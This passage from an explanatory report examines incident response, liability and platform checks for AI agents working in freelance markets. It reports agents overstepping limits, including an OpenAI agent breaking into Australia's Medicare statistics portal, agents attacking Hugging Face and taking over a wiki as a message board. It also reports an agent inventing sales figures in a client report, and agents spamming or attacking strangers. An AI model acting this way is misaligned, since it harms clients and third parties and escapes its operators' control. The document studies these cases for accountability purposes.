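| Report | Informs the platform, the independent person and any regulator | A list of whom to inform and by when |
| Publish | Describes the incident without naming those harmed | Consent forms that mention publication |

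The steps overlap in practice. The operator should tell the first person affected as soon as the agent has stopped, since a full search for others may take days. But the operator has to copy the records before any clean-up, because victims such as Shambaugh may need them as evidence.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that leaks personal data generally has 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Identifying the right authority before the experiment starts saves some of that time.

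Operators need to judge when to send a correction, because each one is another message that the recipient didn't ask for. If an agent's email only wasted two minutes of someone's time, an emailed apology would waste more of it, and a notice on the operator's website is probably enough. But a false claim that someone may rely on needs a direct correction. The charities that read about Heifer International's supposed endorsement needed one, and so did Heifer.

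### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. It didn't find the figure through the normal route, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

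Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to set out a timeline of how long everyone took to respond. The table uses Australian dates. Most reports give the US date of the access, 18 June, which is 84 days before the notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
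| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Most of the delay before the notice came from late detection. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old logs after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Earlier detection could also have prevented the breach. Before it turned to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If that attempt had set off an alarm and someone had been there to act on it, they could have stopped the run before the agent opened any Medicare files.

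Faster notice would have let Services Australia start repairing the portal up to 29 days sooner, though it couldn't have undone the access. In those weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In this case, the delay may therefore have damaged trust in OpenAI more than it damaged the agency's security. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and that the company was later criticised for not raising the breach at the meeting.

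OpenAI also delayed the notice by emailing it to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff. An operator should phone a named person and treat the notice as delivered only when that person confirms receiving it.

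Operators should notify an affected organisation early, even though early findings may be wrong, because the organisation can then search its own systems, which the operator can't do for it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon's conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Waiting four weeks evidently hadn't made OpenAI's notice reliable. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company's later public account included credentials among the things the agent obtained, according to Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026). The first notice should say which findings are preliminary and when the next update will come.

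Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though we have to take the company's word for it.

To repair the damage, OpenAI promised the affected agencies expertise and resources, and offered Australian institutions free use of its most advanced models for cyber defence. The models may well be useful, but the offer also promotes OpenAI's products. It would be better to start by asking the people harmed what they need.

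### Whether the operator has to pay

OpenAI had both developed the model and run the agent, so nobody could dispute which company was responsible. But ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police opened no case because nobody had made a formal complaint, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026).

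In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines will deter such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

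For smaller harms, the best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page linked in the reply showed that this was wrong, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

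Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It decided that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had given Moffatt no reason to doubt the answer. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

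The ruling is sensible, but its scope is narrow. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also about negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. A client who hires an agent because it invented five years of experience might have a similar claim. A stranger who receives an unwanted email usually hasn't lost any money, so the ruling is of little help to them.

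An agent can also bind its operator to a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An agent that accepts a job and promises to deliver it by Friday has therefore probably committed its operator to that deadline. The drafters had much simpler programs in mind, and it is harder to predict how a court would treat an agent that agrees to something its operator had forbidden. A client who couldn't have known about the ban has a stronger argument than the operator.

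Since January 2026, a California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove their case, including that the AI caused the harm.

### Other possible defendants

The operator is usually the easiest defendant to hold responsible, because it chose the agent's goal, tools and limits and has a contract with the client. The client usually has no contract with the model's developer. To win against the developer, the client would probably have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless, which is hard when the operator wrote the prompt and built the harness. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they compensate people for injury,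 damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as the cost of a missed deadline.

A freelance platform is even harder to hold liable. Its terms usually limit what it owes, and in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. But a platform that is still holding the client's payment can return it without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

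None of these rules helps much when the operator is anonymous, as in Shambaugh's case. A US court can let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and order a website to reveal who holds an account, but this process costs far more than a $120 job is worth. Moffatt at least knew which company to sue. So putting the operator's name in every message probably protects outside parties more than most of the law described here.

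### Incident registers

Reporting an incident publicly lets other operators learn from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a register that automatically collects news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to classify and summarise them. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone and has editors check them, but its entries are also based largely on press reports.

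A register like this can contain only what journalists have found, and failures that affect one client and a $120 payment will almost never make the news. The Medicare breach couldn't have been listed before late September, three months after it happened. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a long-dormant German wiki as a message board. OpenAI didn't disclose this until outside researchers had published a report on roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

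Press coverage also distorts the entries that do appear. A strange or funny failure gets more articles than a dull and costly one, and later articles can repeat an error in the first. When an AI writes the summary, as in the OECD's entry on Andon Market, a reader can't tell which claims anyone has checked. Registers are therefore useful for finding kinds of failure to add to a list of harms, but not for estimating how common those failures are.

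Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome it and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify people. One of the Australian recommendations, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), also covers near misses and suggests protections for developers who disclose them. Reports of near misses are valuable because near misses are probably more common than harms and rarely reach the press. But the planned standards apply to companies that make the most advanced models, so reporting would remain voluntary for most people who run a freelance agent.

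An operator who reports should include how many actions the agent took. Other operators learn far more from "two bad reports in 15 deliveries" than from "an agent invented figures".

### One botched job in the example trial

On the fifth day of the example trial, a client asks the agent to summarise a year of sales from a spreadsheet. The file fails to open, and the agent makes up the totals. The report looks tidy, so the reviewer approves it. The client accepts it, and the platform releases the $120. The next morning the client notices that the totals don't match the bank statements and writes to the contact address. By then the client has sent the report to an accountant.

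The operator pauses the agent and the deletion of its files. Within an hour, the responsible person phones the client, admits that the agent invented the figures, and promises an update by the end of the day.

A search of the log for files that failed to open turns up two more jobs. In one, the agent had asked the client for a new copy, so nothing went wrong. In the other, it had invented figures again, and the client hasn't noticed. The operator tells that client the same day. A person then redoes both reports that contained invented figures, and the client from the original job gets a short correction to forward to the accountant.

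The figures in the table are based on three assumptions: a person takes three hours to redo each report, the first client lost two hours, and each hour is worth $30.

| Cost | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | $120 | $120 |
| Redoing the report | $90 | $90 |
| The client's lost time | $60 | $0 |
| Total | $270 | $210 |

The fault costs $480, as much as the agent earns from four jobs. The operator expected about three of the 60 jobs to go wrong, which would cost $810 at $270 each. Refunding open jobs may take another $600, so the operator should set aside about $1,400 before the trial. The operator has to provide this money because the agent hasn't earned anything on the first day. The reserve wouldn't cover a serious leak, which is one more reason to refuse files that contain personal details.

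The operator reports the fault to the platform and to the independent person. Two of the first 15 jobs have now harmed a client, one short of the three that would have forced a pause. The harness now blocks any delivery if a client's file failed to open, and the reviewer must compare a few figures in each report with the client's data. The operator repeats part of the closed trial with damaged files, and the agent goes back to work once the independent person agrees in writing. The operator counts both jobs as failures in the published results, although only one client complained.

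## What a freelance platform can check

The operator in the example trial watches its agent closely and reports its faults. Many agents that look for work or hire people are not supervised this way, and the platform they use may be the only other party able to notice a pattern.

### What a platform sees

A platform knows at least who each account holder claimed to be, and it has a record of the bids, messages, payments and disputes that pass through its site. If an agent falsely tells 400 clients that it has a certificate, each client sees one plausible claim, but the platform can compare all 400. It can also notice when many agents are writing to the same person, which their separate operators can't.

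Upwork (2026), one of the largest freelance platforms, reports more than 12 million messages for 2025. Nobody could read them all, so programs check accounts when people open them, post jobs or send messages. The programs look for scams, malware, attempts to take payment outside the platform and, since 2025, unauthorised bots. Users also submitted 240,800 reports, and the company acted on about a third.

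These checks are mainly designed to catch fraud, and an agent can do harm without behaving like a fraudster. In the example trial, the agent invented sales figures for two clients. Both jobs would have looked successful to the platform, because the agent delivered the files and the clients accepted them. A platform also can't see the agent's prompt, its reasoning, or anything it does on other websites, so it would have no warning of an attack like the one MJ Rathbun published on a blog.

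### What Upwork and Fiverr allow

Upwork bans automation it hasn't approved. Its *Use bots and other automation properly* defines a bot so broadly that a browser extension for refreshing a page on a timer can count as one. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent block. A user can apply for a key that gives a program authorised access, but sending proposals in bulk is still forbidden.

Upwork announced that any client or freelancer could connect an agent to their account from 10 August 2026. The agent doesn't get an account of its own. An executive explained that agents had begun trying to log in on behalf of users who wanted to hire someone.

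ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), a third-party record of changes to the company's terms, sets out the rules of an earlier test of this feature. The agent could search and read freely. It could draft proposals, messages and job posts, but the user had to confirm each one before it went out. Only the user could sign contracts or move money. Everything the agent wrote to other users had to be labeled as created by an AI agent, and the user was responsible for whatever the agent did. Upwork's instructions for connecting Claude still include the confirmation step, and an operator should assume that the label is still mandatory too.

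Fiverr permits AI in every category of work, but only to support a freelancer's own skill and effort, not to replace them. Freelancers don't have to list all their tools. But if a client asks for work without AI, the freelancer must respect that and is expected to disclose how they plan to do the job. Fiverr's *Community Standards* also ban using automated tools to send mass messages.

| What the agent would do | Upwork | Fiverr |
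|---|---|---|
| Hold an account | No, it works through its user's account | No, because AI can't replace the freelancer |
| Bid and send messages | Yes, if the user confirms each one | Not in bulk |
| Deliver work | Yes, through the user's account | Only with real input from the freelancer |
| Disclose that it is an AI | Yes, with a label | Mainly when the client asks for work without AI |

An agent that bids and delivers work entirely on its own would therefore break the rules of both platforms. Those rules don't establish Freelancer.com's position, so an operator should get that company's answer in writing before starting a trial there. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* is stricter than the first two platforms' rules. Clients there pay for human judgement, so a worker who uses a bot to complete tasks can lose their account and the money in it.

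Some newer marketplaces are built for agents. In *I Registered My AI Agent on a Freelance Marketplace*, Edvisage Global, a company that sells safety tools for agents, describes registering its own agent on one called ClawGig. The company says it had to provide details including skills, a picture and a contact email, but no proof of who ran the agent. The agent looked for work every 20 minutes overnight and found no open jobs in any category. Operators may therefore find that the least restrictive sites also have the fewest clients.

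### iLands

iLands, a US platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026, lets people create agents with their own identity, memory, goals and assets. It displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, as Mint reports. The agents use up tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for a model's work, and can earn more by selling services. This gives an agent without customers a reason to write to strangers.

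In September, the agents' emails reached journalists, lawyers and academics. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the offers that 404 Media received. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another claimed to be watching exposed surveillance cameras and offered to describe the footage for a fee. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week, some less than half an hour apart. In most of them, the agents asked him for donations or payment for work.

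Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails. If so, many agents chose the same expert independently, and each may have written to him only once or twice. A limit on each agent's emails would have done little for Sebo. He needed a limit on how many iLands agents could write to one person, which only iLands could enforce. Tang said the company was reviewing such measures, as well as limits on sending.

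The platform is so large that even modest habits among its agents take up many hours of people's time. If each of 81,000 agents sent one email a week that took two minutes to read, the recipients would spend 2,700 hours a week reading them.

iLands says it also relies on the safety measures built into the underlying models, on spam filters and on platform rules, and that agents can report bad behaviour. Its co-founder Lijin Chen admitted that the company can't guarantee these will stop malicious conduct, especially when users try to provoke it. But the September emails didn't require a malicious user. iLands added an unsubscribe link only after people had complained, almost nine months after the AI Village's email to Rob Pike caused similar anger. The link works for all iLands email, but nobody can use it before receiving at least one message.

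### RentAHuman

On RentAHuman, agents hire people for tasks that need a body, such as checking that a shop exists. The Decoder reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, first offered his time there at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for a $10 job to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and heard nothing. An agent called Adi tried to hire him to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a start-up. It sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Last, he took a taxi to pick up flyers to put up for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days, he had earned nothing.

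One reporter's two days show that a worker can lose time and money before a job begins, when the platform has no payment to protect yet. They are too little evidence to show how workers usually fare.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up for the site, raises the question of who the employer is. An agent isn't a legal person, so the other party to the contract could be its developer, the account's owner or the platform. The account's owner seems the most sensible answer, because that person chose to let the agent make offers. But this helps the worker only if the platform reveals who the owner is.

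It is also unclear whether the worker is an employee. Courts in different countries have disagreed about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes and fares. The lawyer argues that the more exactly an agent specifies a task, the more the arrangement looks like employment. That is plausible for someone who works for the same agent for weeks, but less so for someone who runs a single errand. Andon Labs avoided the question at its San Francisco shop by employing the staff itself.

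The commentary also describes how an agent could help someone stalk a victim. The agent could pay one worker to note when the victim leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless on its own, and no worker knows about the other errands. The platform could find the pattern, but only if it reviews all of an account's jobs together.

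### Why cheap bids can make a market worse

A platform could avoid much of this trouble by banning agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons not to, based on transaction costs. These are the costs of finding someone to deal with, comparing prices, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Agents can do much of this work cheaply, so people can make deals that weren't previously worth the effort. A client's agent could compare thousands of freelancers instead of the first ten. A freelancer could describe the jobs they like in a paragraph, and an agent could rank every opening for them.

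When a tailored application takes almost no effort, the market also becomes congested. Each job attracts more applications, and the employer finds it harder to choose well. Every applicant still gains by applying for more jobs, even if the market works worse for everyone. Applications also become less informative, because a carefully written letter no longer shows that the applicant cared enough to write it.

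An agent's bid can cost far less to write than to read. Edvisage Global estimated that its agent could assess a job and draft a proposal for about $0.002. If a client's time is worth $30 an hour, the minute spent reading that proposal costs $0.50, or 250 times as much. For a $120 job, reading 20 bids would take $10 worth of the client's time, and reading 200 would take $100 worth. The client could use an agent to read the bids, but operators would then tailor their proposals to that agent.

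The economists' argument is a good reason to admit agents, but not to let them bid for free. Much depends on whether the platform can hold operators responsible for the burdens they place on others.

### Verified operators and labels

Verifying an operator's identity gives the person harmed by an agent someone to hold responsible. It would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by an agent whose operator is still anonymous. Verification doesn't make the agent more reliable, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone can pass a login check and then hand the account to an agent. If the platform bans that person, they can open another account.

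Honest users have to give up some privacy to be verified, and some can't pass at all. The Iranian lawyer couldn't take paid tasks on RentAHuman because of his country. A stricter system, such as an iris scan that proves each user is a different human, would make duplicate accounts harder to create, but it works only if most people join. A reasonable compromise is for the platform to verify every operator who connects an agent and give the operator's name to anyone who deals with that agent.

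A label prevents a different harm, that of a client hiring an AI without knowing it. The platform should add the label itself, because an agent that writes its own could leave it out. Labels may cause honest operators to lose jobs to people who use AI secretly. An agent that controls an ordinary browser, or a freelancer who pastes in an agent's text, can avoid the label. Clients may then assume that every unlabelled bid comes from a human, which makes undisclosed agents more convincing.

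Platforms can search for unlabelled agents, but they will also catch innocent people. Upwork acknowledges that ordinary browser extensions can trigger its penalties, and it makes no exceptions for tools that automate use of the site.

### Limits, fees and held payments

Limits on bids and messages reduce wasted time and slow the spread of false claims. On Upwork, a freelancer who uses Claude can't send messages about a proposal until the client writes first. A similar rule for agents that hire people would have stopped Adi from sending more than one message on RentAHuman before getting a reply, but Adi could still have emailed Rogers. Limits also fail when an operator spreads the bids over several accounts, so they depend on verification. A low limit mainly hurts honest newcomers, who may need many bids to win their first job.

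A fee for each bid is more flexible. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add charges or limits, and Upwork already makes freelancers spend tokens called Connects on proposals. Ignoring the cost of the work, an operator who pays only $0.002 per bid breaks even on a $120 job by winning one bid in 60,000. Adding a $0.50 fee, to match the value of the client's reading time, would raise the break-even rate to about one in 240. That would discourage the worst bulk bidding, but an agent that wins one bid in 100 would still make money.

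In the example trial, the fee adds $200, or $3.33 for each job the agent wins. A newcomer who wins one bid in 100 would pay $50 per job, a serious burden. A platform that sells bids also earns more when people send more of them, so it shouldn't rely on fees alone. Clients can face a similar test. According to ConductAtlas, clients in a pilot called Upwork Now need a minimum balance before they can message freelancers.

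Holding the payment until the client accepts the work protects the client from an agent that delivers nothing or something obviously wrong. It doesn't help when the fault is hidden, as with the invented sales figures, or when the client pays outside the normal process. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, bonuses on Upwork are non-refundable and not eligible for help with disputes, so if an agent persuades a client to pay a bonus, that payment is unprotected. Holding payments also makes honest freelancers wait for their money, sometimes because a client is slow to approve good work. A deadline for the client's decision limits the wait.

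### Human disputes and shared bans

Automated enforcement makes mistakes, and a person who can hear both sides can correct them. In 2025, Upwork's staff reviewed all 110,487 appeals against suspensions for breaking content rules and lifted the suspension in 32,980 cases, or 30%. This isn't the error rate for all suspensions, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the user supplies new details.

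Human review takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per appeal, staff would have needed about 18,400 hours to review them all. The median appeal took eight hours to resolve, during which a freelancer may be unable to work. Agents could make the queue much longer, because they can file complaints and replies faster than anyone can read them. Platforms may have to charge a deposit when an agent files a dispute, and refund it if the complaint is reasonable.

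When a dispute involves AI, Fiverr considers what the client said about AI beforehand, whether the work is accurate and suits the client's needs, and how much the freelancer contributed. Accuracy matters most to a client who received invented figures, but a reviewer can't judge it without opening the client's files.

A ban on one platform doesn't stop an operator from moving to another. Upwork forbids suspended users from opening new accounts, and so does Fiverr's *Our Community Standards*, but each rule covers only that company's site. Platforms could close this gap by sharing a record of bans. The record would have to list operators, because an operator can rename an agent or change its model in minutes, and banning a model would punish everyone else who uses it.

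Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. Upwork requires its automated systems to be at least 95% accurate before they can block accounts permanently. If 5% of 1,000 shared bans were wrong, 50 people would lose access to work on every participating platform. Platforms should share a ban only after the person has had a chance to appeal, and should set an expiry date for each one. Someone with a borrowed identity could still get around a shared ban. Shared bans are the riskiest of these measures for honest users, so platforms should probably adopt them last.

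### Hosting the example trial

On Upwork, the operator couldn't run the example trial as planned, because the plan allows 510 outward actions without approval. A person would have to confirm all 880 proposals and messages, and probably the 60 deliveries. At three minutes each, the confirmations would take 47 hours instead of 21.5. A person would also have to accept each of the 60 offers on Upwork's website.

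The operator's notice to clients can also break platform rules, because it includes a human contact. Upwork forbids users to exchange contact details before a contract is in place, and Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025) warns that breaking this rule can lead to permanent suspension. A careful operator could therefore lose the account for trying to be open with clients.

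A written agreement with the platform could solve both problems. The platform would allow the planned approvals for one account and four weeks, under these conditions:

| Condition | What the platform does | Why the operator's own controls aren't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies the operator and shows its name on every proposal | Clients can't check the name themselves |
| Label and notice | Adds both, with a link to a person through its own message system | The operator can't share contact details |
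| Limits | Allows 25 proposals a day, 400 in total and five open jobs | The agent's harness could fail |
| Payment | Holds the money for seven days after acceptance | Clients may find faults late |
| Disputes | Names an employee who can suspend the agent | The operator may overlook or dismiss complaints |
| Records | Gives the independent person a weekly count of complaints | Some clients will complain only to the platform |

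The client who received invented sales figures noticed the fault only the next morning. With the longer hold, the platform could still have refunded the $120 without relying on the operator. At three jobs a day, the platform would be holding up to about $1,800 for jobs that clients had already accepted. An operator with a research budget can wait a week for that money, but many human freelancers can't, so the rule should apply only to the trial.

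The platform earns fees when the agent does well, so it has its own reason to keep the trial going. The independent person should therefore still decide whether the agent can resume work after a pause.

Unlike the operator, the platform can also measure how much work the agent takes from other freelancers. It could pick 800 suitable jobs and let the agent bid on 400 of them, chosen at random. If the agent won 60 jobs and people won 60 fewer in that half than in the other, all of the agent's jobs would probably have gone to people otherwise. If people won only 40 fewer, about 20 of the agent's clients would probably have hired nobody. The estimate would be rough, because if about half the clients normally hire someone, chance alone could change the difference by nearly 30 jobs in either direction. The platform would need to combine several trials to get a clear answer.
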